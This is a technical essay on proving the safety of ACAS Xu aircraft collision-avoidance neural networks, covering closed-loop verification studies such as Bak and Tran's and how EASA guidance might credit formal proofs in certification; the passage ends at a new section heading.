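The proofs do not show that aircraft stay apart, because each of the ten properties restricts a single advisory, while separation depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft move in between. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the networks together with the aircraft motion and found encounters that end in a near mid-air collision even with perfect sensors and an intruder that never turns.

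### Why one correct decision is not enough

Suppose an intruder is straight ahead and a property requires the network to advise a turn. A network that alternates each second between advising a weak left turn and a weak right turn satisfies the property every time, but the ownship's heading only swings by 1.5 degrees and back, so it continues almost straight ahead into the intruder. Genin, Papusha and colleagues list the cumulative effect of multiple decisions among the main challenges in verifying such networks in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*.

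A proof that aircraft stay apart has to cover a repeating cycle. A network receives the state and gives an advisory, the aircraft follows it for a second, and the new state becomes the next input. The advisory also helps determine which of the 45 networks runs next. Closed-loop verification means proving something about this whole cycle over time. Researchers call the ten properties open-loop because each concerns a single run of a network.

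### Safe regions for a manoeuvre

The earliest of these proofs came in 2015, when Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues examined the ACAS X tables that produce climb and descend advisories for large aircraft. The tables define about 29 million interpolation regions, too many to verify directly together with the aircraft's motion, so the group worked out, for each advisory, the intruder positions that carry no risk of collision if the pilot complies.

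Take the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The pilot must accelerate upwards at a quarter of g or more until the aircraft reaches that rate. The slowest response that still complies gives the lowest path the aircraft can take. With v for the current vertical speed, V for the advised one and a for the acceleration, the height gained after t seconds is

h(t) = vt + at²/2, until t = (V − v)/a

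h(t) = Vt − (V − v)²/2a, from then on

An intruder below is safe if, at every moment, it is either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below this path. A quicker response only takes the ownship higher.

For example, suppose the ownship is flying level and an intruder at the same height is closing at 500 feet per second. The ownship reaches a climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, after 3.1 seconds. From then on, it has gained 25t − 39 feet at t seconds into the maneuver. An intruder that starts 5,500 feet ahead comes within 500 feet horizontally after ten seconds, when the ownship is 211 feet above it, so the advisory is safe. An intruder that starts 3,000 feet ahead gets that close after five seconds, when the ownship has gained only 86 feet, so the advisory comes too late.

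Jeannin and his co-authors used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, which combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. They proved that no near mid-air collision can occur as long as every advisory falls within its safe region. The theorem holds however many times the advisory changes, and a second version covers pilots who react late. Speeds and accelerations appear in the theorem as symbols, so it also applies to later versions of the system.

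They then compared the regions with the July 2014 tables. Of 4,461,600 head-on states, 44,306 (about 1%) failed the test. No advisory could have guaranteed separation in 11,524 of these, but a different advisory would have been safe in the other 32,782.

In one failure, an intruder is 4,000 feet ahead and 600 feet above, closing at 200 feet per second. The ownship is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute and the intruder is descending at 1,500. If both continue as they are, the ownship climbs past the intruder's altitude well before they meet and passes 560 feet above it. The table advises the ownship not to climb. If the pilot levels off, the intruder passes only about 30 feet above.

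ACAS X can still correct such an advisory a few seconds later, and its designers accept some weak first advisories to avoid disturbing pilots unnecessarily. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal et al., 2016) therefore defines a more lenient condition. An advisory is "safeable" if it causes no collision before the next advisory takes effect and if a stronger or opposite one can then keep the aircraft apart.

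The group checked this condition at all 648 billion states stored in the next version of the tables, which took eight days on 480 processor cores. Depending on the assumed delay and acceleration, between 32 million and 899 million states, or at most 0.14% of the total, failed although another advisory would have passed. The condition is somewhat stricter than necessary, so some of these states are harmless, but others are not. In one, the ownship is descending at 2,000 feet per minute and an intruder 300 feet above it is descending at 3,000. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. The strongest descend advisory is only 2,500 feet per minute, so the intruder catches up, whereas an early climb would have avoided the intruder.

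ACAS X interpolates between its stored states, and the check did not cover the interpolated values. For the tables, the check was therefore a very thorough test and not a proof.

### Checking networks against the safe regions

The safeable condition can turn proofs about single outputs into a proof about a whole encounter. If a network picks a safeable advisory whenever one exists, an encounter that starts in a safeable state will stay in a safeable state throughout. Julian and colleagues tried this in their 2019 study of safe regions, using VerticalCAS, a simplified, open-source imitation of the ACAS X logic for large aircraft.

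Reluplex found a counterexample in 3,957 of 42,032 queries, or 9.4%. In about two thirds of these, the network gave "clear of conflict" where it should have alerted. The counterexamples were not caused by approximating the regions' edges with straight lines. A separate run on one network produced 1,476 counterexamples at each of five segment lengths, whether the boundary was drawn slightly too wide or slightly too narrow.

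Some of the failures come from the requirement itself. In places, a region where only a climb is safeable meets, at a single point, a region where only a descent is safeable. The network would have to switch advisories at exactly that point, which no approximation can be expected to do. Julian and colleagues suggest requiring a correct choice only where at least two advisories are safeable, which gives the network some room to switch. They had not yet worked out what this condition would guarantee.

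### Following encounters forwards

Forward reachability does without safe regions. It starts from every state in which an encounter can begin and computes all the states that can follow. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, applied it to HorizontalCAS, an imitation of an early ACAS Xu with 40 small networks. They divided the state space into 74.1 million cells and repeated the same steps for each second of flight:

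- For every cell that an encounter can have reached, ReluVal finds all the advisories that the network could give anywhere in the cell.
- For each of these advisories, the equations of motion give a region that contains every possible state one second later.
- Every cell that this region touches joins the reachable set for the next second.

The computation stops when the set includes a near mid-air collision or no longer changes. If the set stops changing without including one, the aircraft will always stay apart.

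This method cannot miss a possible collision, but it can report an impossible one. It assumes that the network could give an advisory anywhere in a cell, even if it does so only in one corner. It also includes the whole of any cell that the computed region touches. The resulting overestimate grows with every step. Suppose the cells are 100 feet wide, and a position that starts between 0 and 100 feet increases by 130 feet each second. After one second the true range is 130 to 230 feet, which the method expands to 100 to 300 to cover whole cells. After two seconds the true range is 260 to 360, but the computed one is 230 to 430, which expands to 200 to 500. The true range stays 100 feet wide, while the computed range widens by 100 feet every second. Smaller cells reduce the error, but there are more of them to check.

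Julian and Kochenderfer proved that HorizontalCAS keeps the aircraft at least 1,046 feet apart at checks made once a second. Their aircraft fly at fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second, so the distance changes by at most 385 feet in a second and cannot fall below about 850 feet between checks. The 14.8 billion ReluVal queries took 227 processor-hours.

However, the proof failed when the turn rates could vary even slightly. After the networks were retrained to alert more often, it held with a variation of 0.2 degrees per second. Initial attempts at a proof for aircraft flying at equal speeds also failed. With position errors of up to 5%, ReluVal took about a hundred times as long. The proof failed in this case because in many cells the network could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn and might keep alternating between them.

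A three-second pilot delay had a similar effect on VerticalCAS. The network kept reversing its advisory while the pilot was still following an older one. Julian and Kochenderfer restored the guarantee with a rule outside the network that blocks a second reversal.

The ACAS Xu networks are larger, and the aircraft's speeds vary. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) puts guaranteed bounds on both the aircraft's motion and the network's output, and splits any group of starting states it cannot prove safe. This gave the first sound guarantees for the whole system of aircraft and network, but not a complete proof. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, uses nnenum and a related tool to follow selected encounters. Bak and Tran point out that this earlier work covers only specific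 scenarios with small sets of starting states.

### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran work backwards from near mid-air collisions, which all end in the same small zone around an aircraft, although the encounters can begin in a vast number of ways.

They also avoid needing a verifier by rounding the state before each network run, which they call quantisation. All states in the same small box then receive the same advisory, so running the network once gives the advisory for the whole box. The method therefore works for networks of any size or type.

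Only relative positions matter, so Bak and Tran place the intruder at a fixed point, flying east, at the moment of collision. They begin with steps of 500 feet for positions, 100 feet per second for speeds and 1.5 degrees for headings. The number of boxes to check is

4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200

for the positions, the ownship's speeds, the intruder's speeds, the headings and the five possible last advisories. The final factor of two distinguishes aircraft that have been at the same height throughout from aircraft that are only just losing vertical separation.

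For each box, the program runs the motion backwards for one second under the last advisory. The turn rate is constant during that second, which makes the equations linear, so the program can compute the earlier states exactly. It then runs the networks on those states and discards every box in which they would not have given that advisory. It repeats this for the remaining boxes, going back one more second each time. If no boxes remain, the collision cannot happen. If the program reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a near mid-air collision.

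Such an encounter might be a product of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replay it on the original networks. If the aircraft stay apart in the replay, Bak and Tran make the rounding finer and search again. They prove that this process ends either with a proof for a rounded system or with a real counterexample. With the full range of speeds, the process usually found a real counterexample in less than a minute.

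They describe four in detail:

| Encounter | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Final distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn at the edge of the range | 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | 309 ft |
| Turn into the intruder's path | 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | 254 ft |
| Fast ownship | 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | 498.5 ft |
| Slower intruder | 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | under 500 ft |

The turn into the intruder's path is the most worrying. The intruder approaches from behind on a course that would take it past the ownship's right side. The published starting state implies that the aircraft would pass about 4,250 feet apart if the ownship flew straight. The networks command a right turn when the intruder is nine nautical miles away, and keep the ownship turning right for almost a minute until the two aircraft meet. None of the ten properties covers any moment of this encounter, so even proofs of all ten could not have revealed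 it.

In the encounter at the edge of the range, the networks command a right turn as soon as the intruder is close enough for the system to react. Under the same equations of motion, a weak left turn begun in the same second and held would have kept the aircraft about 2,700 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might help, but in this encounter the system already had enough time and commanded a turn in the wrong direction.

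The collision with the slower intruder has a different cause. The networks receive the intruder's direction as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees. Both extremes mean directly behind, but as inputs they are as far apart as possible. Seconds before the collision, the intruder's direction crosses from one extreme to the other, and the advisory jumps from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. HorizontalCAS has no such jump, because its networks receive the intruder's position as map coordinates. The two aircraft also fly at quite ordinary speeds, about 66 and 231 knots, whereas the intruders in the other three encounters fly at 650 knots or more.

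The fast ownship is a marginal case, only 1.5 feet inside the 500-foot limit.

### How often it happens

To see whether ordinary testing would have found these failures, Bak and Tran also ran 150 million random encounters at equal height and another 150 million in which the aircraft lose vertical separation on the way. They report the results per 1.5 million encounters, the number used in the original evaluation of the networks. At equal height, an average of 17.07 ended in a near mid-air collision, or one in 88,000. When the aircraft lost vertical separation on the way, the average was 0.07, or one in about 21 million, so a test of the original size would have had a 7% chance of finding one.

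These figures show how much random testing misses. In every equal-height failure it found, the intruder was flying at 928 feet per second or more, but the backward search found one at 390. The figures are not accident rates, because the encounters were spread evenly over all speeds and angles, unlike real traffic.

Bak and Tran could prove safety only under narrower conditions. They proved the rounded system safe for ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. When they fixed the speeds as in HorizontalCAS, a proof took 61 seconds on 128 virtual processors, or about two processor-hours.

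The proofs hold only if the system on the aircraft also rounds the network's inputs. Bak and Tran think this could appeal to certification authorities, since a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table. The proofs also check the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two fast aircraft can approach each other at up to 2,400 feet per second, so they could cross the 1,000-foot collision zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that slightly enlarging the sets of states would fix this, but they did not do so.

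The counterexamples depend less on their assumptions than the proofs do. Bak and Tran's assumptions favour the system, and real intruders do sometimes fly straight, so these encounters would still be possible if the assumptions were dropped. This justifies their conclusion that the compressed prototype is unsafe, but it does not show that a complete ACAS Xu built around the networks would have collided. Their model leaves out the run-time adjustments to the scores and the vertical part of the system, which might have ordered a climb in time.

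### Do the original tables share the fault?

Bak and Tran did not analyse the tables that the networks copy, and the published evidence does not settle whether the tables would have done better.

The tables may have similar faults. Their design weighs collisions against alerts, so a rare collision can be acceptable if preventing it would take too many alerts. In simulation, the tables led to about as many near mid-air collisions as the final networks, but the simulations included sensor noise and manoeuvring intruders, so the logic was not necessarily the cause. Jeannin and colleagues found unsafe advice in tables under ideal conditions, but those were the vertical tables for large aircraft, which are a separate product.

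The jump between −180 and 180 degrees looks like a fault of the networks, because nothing in their design makes the two angles equivalent, whereas a table can store the same scores for both. The two wrong turns may already be in the table, or compressing the table into a network may have introduced them.

Replaying the four encounters with the tables would answer most of this and take very little time, but most outside researchers do not have the tables. Julian and Kochenderfer built their imitations because some of the ACAS X systems were not public.

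### What each study assumes

All of these studies consider only two aircraft, and the intruder never reacts to the ownship. Their other assumptions differ:

| Study | System | Sensing | Intruder | Response to advisories | Speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeannin and colleagues | ACAS X vertical tables | Perfect | Straight, at a constant climb or descent rate | Delay of 0 to 5 seconds | Full range of the tables |
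| Julian and colleagues | VerticalCAS networks | Perfect | Straight | Immediate | Full range of climb rates |
| Julian and Kochenderfer | HorizontalCAS networks | Perfect; proof failed with 5% error | Straight; turns up to 0.2°/s after retraining | Immediate | Fixed at 200 and 185 ft/s |
| Bak and Tran | ACAS Xu networks | Perfect | Straight | Immediate and exact | Full range of the networks |

The assumption that the intruder flies straight is the hardest to drop. Julian and Kochenderfer note that an intruder as fast and agile as the ownship could chase it into a collision, so safety cannot be proved if the intruder may make any manoeuvre. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer criticise earlier analyses for severely restricting the intruder, and treat the encounter as a game between the two aircraft.

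Another option is to prove a bound on the probability of a collision. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) argues for this because ordinary reachability analysis counts a system as unsafe if there is any chance of a collision. The bound then depends on how likely each manoeuvre is, which a proof about the network cannot establish.

Much of the work on the ACAS Xu networks is still open-loop, including the 2026 competition benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) is also open-loop and tests its method on one of the ten properties. Closed-loop problems have a separate competition, which Manzanas Lopez et al. (2022) describe as complementary to the open-loop one. Sheikhi and Bak (2023) have published closed-loop ACAS Xu benchmarks for it, with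 a choice of two aircraft models. One is the idealised model from Bak and Tran's study, which can start a turn instantly, and the other is an F-16, which has to bank first.

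## What does EASA guidance accept a proof as evidence for?

EASA's guidance on machine learning covers training a network, verifying it and putting it on an aircraft. Two of its objectives for this work mention formal methods, which prove mathematically how a design behaves. For the objective on robustness in adverse conditions, EASA calls formal methods promising but still too local. For the objective on converting the trained network into the version that flies, EASA expects applicants to need formal methods. For the other objectives, it suggests tests, measurements, analysis and expert review, though an applicant may propose a proof instead. The guidance is not binding until EASA applies it to a particular project.

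### The W-shaped process

Avionics developers traditionally draw their development process as a V. Engineers work down the left side, turning aircraft requirements into system requirements, then component requirements, then code. They work up the right side by testing the code, the component and the system, each against the requirements at the same level. The process depends on tracing code to requirements, which nobody can do for a neural network's parameters.

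In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, EASA wants learning assurance to show that a system behaves as intended at an appropriate level of performance, and that the trained model is robust and works well enough on data it was not trained on.

The agency developed the idea with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight control software. Their first joint project ran from July 2019 to March 2020, used a landing guidance system as its example, and introduced a W-shaped process in place of the V. The second ended in May 2021 and worked out the later steps on a system that detects other aircraft visually. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the whole process:

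1. Engineers write the requirements for the learned component.
2. They collect and prepare the data, and divide it into sets for training, validation and testing.
3. They choose the candidate networks, the measures of success and the software for training.
4. They train networks and compare them on the validation data.
5. They verify the trained model on the test data.
6. They convert the trained model into an inference model for the aircraft's computer.
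7. They verify the inference model and integrate it into the component.
8. They check independently that they handled the data and the learning correctly.
9. They verify the requirements on the finished system.

The W has training at its first low point, verification of the trained model at its middle peak, the conversion at its second low point, and the final step at its end. The first and last steps use established system development methods.

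Proofs about the ACAS Xu networks belong to step 5, because researchers ran their verifiers on trained networks. The closed-loop studies fit step 5 less well because they include the motion of the aircraft. They would support a requirement on the whole system at step 9, for which EASA refers to existing standards.

Developers may return to earlier steps as often as they need. But if a failure at step 5 leads them to change the data or the training, EASA warns that the test data may lose its independence and that they may need a new test set.

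EASA published its first guidance on this basis in December 2021, for Level 1 systems, which assist a human. Issue 02, whose release AIN (2024) reported in early March 2024, added Level 2, in which human and machine work as a team. It left Level 3, advanced automation, to a later issue.

### Objectives and anticipated means of compliance

Issue 02 lists objectives and, under most of them, an "anticipated" means of compliance that describes the evidence EASA has in mind. EASA calls these means anticipated because it expects research, certification projects and industry standards to complete them. Formal methods appear only in the means of compliance, so the objectives neither require a proof nor rule one out.

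Objective DA-01 calls for a plan that addresses every objective and details the applicant's proposed means of compliance. A manufacturer could therefore propose a proof where EASA suggests tests, but would have to convince the agency to accept it. The manufacturer would also have little official guidance on choosing a verifier. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that no regulatory guidelines yet exist on the tools and methods for concepts such as the ODD.

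These are the main objectives in plain words:

| Objective | What the applicant must show | Evidence EASA suggests | Formal methods named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA-02, DA-03, DA-07 | The requirements and the ODD are complete and correct | Written requirements, expert review | No |
| DM-01 to DM-08 | The data are accurate, complete and representative | Statistics, coverage analysis, review | No |
| LM-04, LM-14 | Performance on new data will stay close to performance in development | Statistical bounds, a large test set | No |
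| LM-09 | The trained model performs well enough | Measurements on the test data | No |
| LM-10 | The trained model meets its requirements | Tests based on the requirements | No |
| LM-11 | Small changes in training do not upset the result | Analysis of such changes | No |
| LM-12 | The trained model's output is steady across the whole ODD | Normal, edge and corner cases | No |
| LM-13 | The trained model copes with adverse conditions | Edge, abnormal and adversarial cases | Yes, as promising but local |
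| LM-16 | The verification of the trained model is complete | Coverage of requirements and ODD | No |
| IMP-06 | The conversion has not damaged the model's properties | A list of properties and specific methods to check them | Yes, as probably necessary |
| IMP-08 to IMP-11 | The inference model performs, is steady and robust, and meets its requirements | Tests, some on the aircraft's own type of computer | No |

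The strongest wording is in IMP-06. The applicant first lists the properties that the conversion should preserve, and EASA then expects specific methods, "e.g. formal methods", to be necessary. Showing that the conversion preserves these properties is of little use unless the trained network has them, which the applicant must establish under LM-10 to LM-13.

### Meeting the requirements (LM-10)

Under LM-10, the applicant should verify the trained model's behaviour against its requirements. EASA recommends doing this with tests, and analysing the test cases to confirm that they cover every requirement.

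The ten ACAS Xu properties look much like requirements, and a proof of one is stronger evidence than any number of tests in the same region. EASA only recommends testing the trained network, so a proof might replace those tests. It would not replace tests of the finished component that contains the network, because EASA calls requirements-based tests of that component "necessary" in IMP-11.

An engineer would first have to make the property a requirement by writing it into the component's specification under DA-02 and validating it under DA-07. Katz and colleagues did neither because they were testing a verifier.

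Suppose the specification requires an alert whenever an intruder is close ahead and approaching head-on. Property 3 covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet. Whoever wrote the requirement probably meant it to apply at 3,000 feet too, which the proof does not cover. EASA's coverage analysis might not reveal the gap, because it checks whether each requirement has test cases, and a case at 1,600 feet could count as one.

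LM-16 is more demanding and requires the performance evaluation to cover all pairs of ODD parameters. For an ACAS Xu network, this could mean dividing each of the five inputs into ten ranges and testing every combination of ranges for each pair of inputs. There are ten pairs with 100 combinations each, or 1,000 in total. A single test covers ten of these, one for each pair, so about 120 well-chosen tests can cover them all. Those tests would cover only about 0.1% of the 100,000 combinations of all five inputs. The collisions that Bak and Tran found depend on distance, angles and speeds at the same time, so tests that cover every pair could easily miss them.

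### Repeating the training (LM-11)

LM-11 concerns the training procedure. Training usually starts from random values, and the data may contain noise or wrong labels. The applicant must analyse whether different starting values or different errors in the data would have led to a very different network. A proof about one network cannot settle this, because it holds only for that network's constants.

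A manufacturer could still use verifiers to assess its training procedure. It could train the 45 networks several times, with different starting values and slightly altered data, and check the same properties on every version. At the 2026 competition's limit of 116 seconds per case, all 186 cases would take at most six hours for each version. If every version satisfied the properties, that would be better evidence of a reliable procedure than similar average scores. The conclusion about the procedure would still be statistical, because the proofs would cover only a sample of training runs.

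### Steady output over the whole domain (LM-12)

In LM-12, EASA asks the applicant to verify the stability of the trained model, "covering the whole AI/ML constituent ODD". Disturbances expected in operation, such as sensor noise, should not destabilise the output. EASA suggests verification cases for normal situations, singular points, and the edges and corners of the domain.

Verification researchers call a network locally robust at a point if its advisory stays the same within a distance δ of that point. EASA calls this property stability, so a proof of it belongs mainly under LM-12, although LM-13 is the robustness objective.

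Here δ is the size of the disturbance engineers expect. Under LM-02, the applicant must define in the training requirements how stability is measured and what level is acceptable, with disturbances representative of the ODD. For ACAS Xu, δ would have to come from the accuracy of the sensors that track the intruder. The five arbitrary points that Katz and colleagues tested fall far short of meeting LM-12.

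The condition cannot hold at every point in the ODD. The region where the network advises a weak left turn must somewhere meet the region where it advises "clear of conflict", and two inputs on opposite sides of that border can be arbitrarily close together. The tables have such borders too. An applicant therefore has to choose a more lenient condition.

One possibility is to limit how far the scores can move. With Qᵢ(x) for the score of advisory i at input x, the condition is

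|Qᵢ(x) − Qᵢ(x′)| ≤ ε whenever x and x′ are within δ of each other

This is a global condition of the kind that Reluplex could prove only for small networks. A verifier has to analyze two copies of the network together, with 600 hidden units instead of 300. The competition's new format can express such conditions, so tools for them are likely to improve. However, even a tiny change can swap two advisories that score almost equally, and a bound on the scores does not show whether the swap is dangerous.

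A condition on the advisories would address that. The applicant could allow changes between similar advisories, such as a weak and a strong left turn, and forbid a jump from left to right. This condition also needs exceptions, because turning left and turning right can be equally good against an intruder that is exactly head-on.

A third approach is to divide the domain into cells about the size of the sensor error and use a verifier to list every advisory that the network could give in each cell and its neighbours. Where the list has one entry, the advisory is stable. The remaining cells contain the borders between advisories, and an expert can review them or check them in simulation. Julian and Kochenderfer did much of this for HorizontalCAS. They found cells where the network could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, and under LM-12 an applicant would have to explain such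 cells.

All three approaches depend on measuring disturbances correctly. When an intruder is directly behind, its angle can switch between −180 and 180 degrees with almost no movement, and the advisory can change with it, as in one of Bak and Tran's encounters. A proof that treats the two angles as far apart would miss this change, and the network would be proved stable despite it. The engineer needs to define "within δ" by the positions of the aircraft rather than by the network's inputs.

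Of the objectives, LM-12 would benefit most from a proof, because it applies to a continuous domain, which no list of cases can cover. Under LM-16, the applicant should also confirm that the verification of stability covered the whole ODD. However, EASA names no formal methods under LM-12.

### Adverse conditions (LM-13)

LM-13 calls for robustness, meaning acceptable behaviour when conditions are bad or abnormal. EASA suggests tests at the edges and corners of the ODD and tests with data unlike anything the ODD contains. It also asks for "adversarial" tests, which are not based on any requirement but may make the component misbehave.

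Here EASA does name formal methods as a promising means of compliance, although it says they currently "appear to be limited to local evaluations".

The example that EASA then gives uses a solver to find failures. It mentions mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which finds the best solution to a set of linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. A network with ReLUs fits this form. With b and f for the values before and after a ReLU, as in Reluplex, suppose b always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U. The following constraints describe the ReLU exactly:

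f ≥ 0, f ≥ b, f ≤ Uz, f ≤ b − L(1 − z), where z is 0 or 1

The constraints make f equal b when z is 1 and zero when z is 0, so choosing z corresponds to the case split in Reluplex. If z can take any value between 0 and 1, the upper bound on f is the same straight line that α,β-CROWN uses.

Take property 5, which requires "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. The solver looks for the input in this region at which another advisory comes closest to beating "strong right", by minimising

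Q(other advisory) − Q(strong right)

If the minimum is negative, the network's advisory at that input is not "strong right", and the solver has found an adversarial test case. If the minimum is positive for all four other advisories, the network's advisory is "strong right" everywhere in the region, which proves the property.

EASA suggests adding the adversarial inputs to the training data and retraining the network. This uses the solver to find difficult cases, which is useful but modest. A solver run can also end in a proof, but EASA does not indicate under LM-13 how much testing the proof could replace. Earlier proofs must also be run again after retraining.

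Proofs can also cover abnormal inputs, since an engineer can set bounds outside the ODD as easily as inside it. Deciding which outputs would be acceptable there is harder. For example, in ReluVal's test with two aircraft at six knots, the property doesn't specify what a collision-avoidance system should do with that input. It might be better to reject the input before it reaches the network.

### Why ACAS Xu is an exception to "local"

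EASA's reservation is appropriate for networks that process images. A verifier can prove that a network gives the same answer for every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. This result is local because it covers only images close to that photograph, and there are two obstacles to proving a broader one.

The first is the number of inputs. A verifier that halves the range of each input gets 32 boxes from five inputs. It would get 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ boxes, a number with more than 3,000 digits, from a small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels. Better methods avoid most of these splits, but there are far more to avoid with an image.

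Second, nobody can write down the whole domain of a network that takes images as input. "Every view of a runway in fog" cannot be specified precisely the way a speed range of 100 to 1,200 feet per second can. EASA notes in its guidance on data that no one can codify all possible backgrounds of an image. A verifier can only check a region that an engineer has specified, so a faster verifier would not solve this problem.

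Neither obstacle is serious for ACAS Xu. Each of the five inputs is a physical quantity with known limits. Property 7 covers the entire input space of one network, and ReluVal settled it in 2018, six years before EASA published Issue 02. So "limited to local evaluations" was already too broad as a general description of formal methods. It probably reflects the applications EASA knew best, since both projects with Daedalean concerned systems that interpret camera images.

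A manufacturer with a network like those for ACAS Xu could reasonably argue that the reservation does not apply. The manufacturer would then have to show proofs that cover the domain, and most published proofs do not.

### What ForMuLA adds

EASA had already published a broader view of what formal methods can do. It appeared in the April 2023 report on ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), a joint study by EASA and the American avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace.

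According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the agency's summary of the work, formal methods can help to assess a model against a set of key objectives in the concept paper. The summary groups these by subject, and each group has a natural counterpart among the objectives for the trained model:

- compliance with intended behaviour, which corresponds to LM-10;
- stability, which corresponds to LM-12;
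- robustness, which corresponds to LM-13.

The partners also combined formal methods with statistical techniques to assess data quality, and demonstrated this on a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings.

Issue 02, which appeared eleven months later, is more cautious. EASA kept the reference to formal methods for robustness but suggested only tests and verification cases for intended behaviour and stability. An applicant who wants to use a proof for LM-10 or LM-12 can still cite ForMuLA in support, because EASA took part in that study.

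The study recommends no particular method or tool, and it discusses the opportunities mostly from a theoretical perspective. According to EASA's summary, the tools need further development in scalability and applicability, and researchers need to address models with many inputs. This describes the problem more exactly than "local" does, because it ties the difficulty to the size of the network and its input. An ACAS Xu network is small in both respects, with five inputs and 300 hidden units, so scalability is less of a concern for it. The concern about applicability is harder to dismiss, because a few verifiers returned wrong answers in the 2026 competition.

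EASA passed the results to MLEAP, a two-year European research project by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis. In Issue 02, EASA expected MLEAP to help refine the means of compliance for LM-13. It has since published the project's final report, so any refinement would appear in texts after Issue 02.

### Which texts bind an applicant

EASA does not yet have any text specific to machine learning that binds applicants in general. Its reports with Daedalean carry a disclaimer that they are not binding advice and create no expectations about future certification. EASA states in Issue 02 that the objectives in that document are not definitive or detailed guidance and that following them does not guarantee approval.

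EASA can still make an objective such as LM-12 binding on one manufacturer in a particular project, though the objective remains advice for other manufacturers. It can refer to the objective in a certification review item, a document in which it settles a particular question with an applicant. It can also impose a special condition, an additional requirement for a design feature that the existing rules do not cover. EASA reported in its May 2023 roadmap that it was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions.

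EASA is developing general rules for AI in aviation. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025), which responds to the European Union's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, with acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the notice as the first step of rulemaking task RMT.0742. EASA's terms of reference list manufacturers of unmanned aircraft among those the task affects.

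The proposed specifications are general and need a second notice to connect them to the rules for particular kinds of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA confirming this plan. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments on the first notice closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not yet responded to them or issued the second notice. Even after EASA adopts the rules, applicants can either follow an acceptable means of compliance or propose another method and show that it meets the same requirement.

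On 3 June 2026, the agency released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the new issue extends the guidance to Level 3 and to further techniques, including reinforcement learning. The network that Liu and colleagues examined was trained by reinforcement learning, which was outside the scope of Issue 02. The ACAS Xu networks learned from tables, so their training technique does not raise this problem, but their use might. A network that advises a remote pilot would fit Level 1 or 2. A drone that turns on its own without supervision looks more like Level 3, which neither Issue 02 nor the first notice covers.

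It is not yet clear whether EASA will keep the reservation about local evaluations. Its announcements of the two drafts do not mention formal methods, and both texts may change after the consultations. EASA has also rearranged some objectives while turning the guidance into rules. For example, its presentation on NPA 2025-07 marks some ethics objectives to stay as they are and others to move to a different part of the framework. Until EASA adopts a successor, the sentence under LM-13 in Issue 02 is its latest settled wording. A manufacturer planning a proof today should compare that wording with both drafts and ask EASA which version it would apply.

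### The industry standard

EASA also expects to complete its means of compliance with the help of an industry standard. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an American standards body, has worked on AI in aviation since 2019. Its main document is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) presents it as the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment.

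The standard is late. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August to mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides the committee prepared for a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) meeting that September, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Companion reports on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

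Like DO-178C, the standard will have regulatory force where authorities accept it as a means of compliance. If EASA accepts it, the standard's treatment of verification could matter more to an applicant than the short remarks on formal methods in Issue 02. Until then, a manufacturer that wants credit for a proof has to negotiate that credit with EASA project by project.

### The position in the United States

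EASA wrote general objectives first and is now turning them into rules, whereas the FAA prefers to learn from individual applications. The FAA settles new questions with each applicant in an issue paper, which serves much the same purpose as EASA's certification review item. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA plans to define the evidence for specific uses first and develop broader standards later. An American applicant with a proof about a collision-avoidance network would therefore have no numbered objective to cite it against and would have to agree with the FAA on the proof's value as evidence.

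Research in the United States is still preparing for such agreements. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, evaluates current verification and validation methods. It lists collision avoidance among the applications with great potential, but finds that it is still uncertain how to certify them with confidence.

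## How does a certification argument for an ACAS Xu network use proofs?

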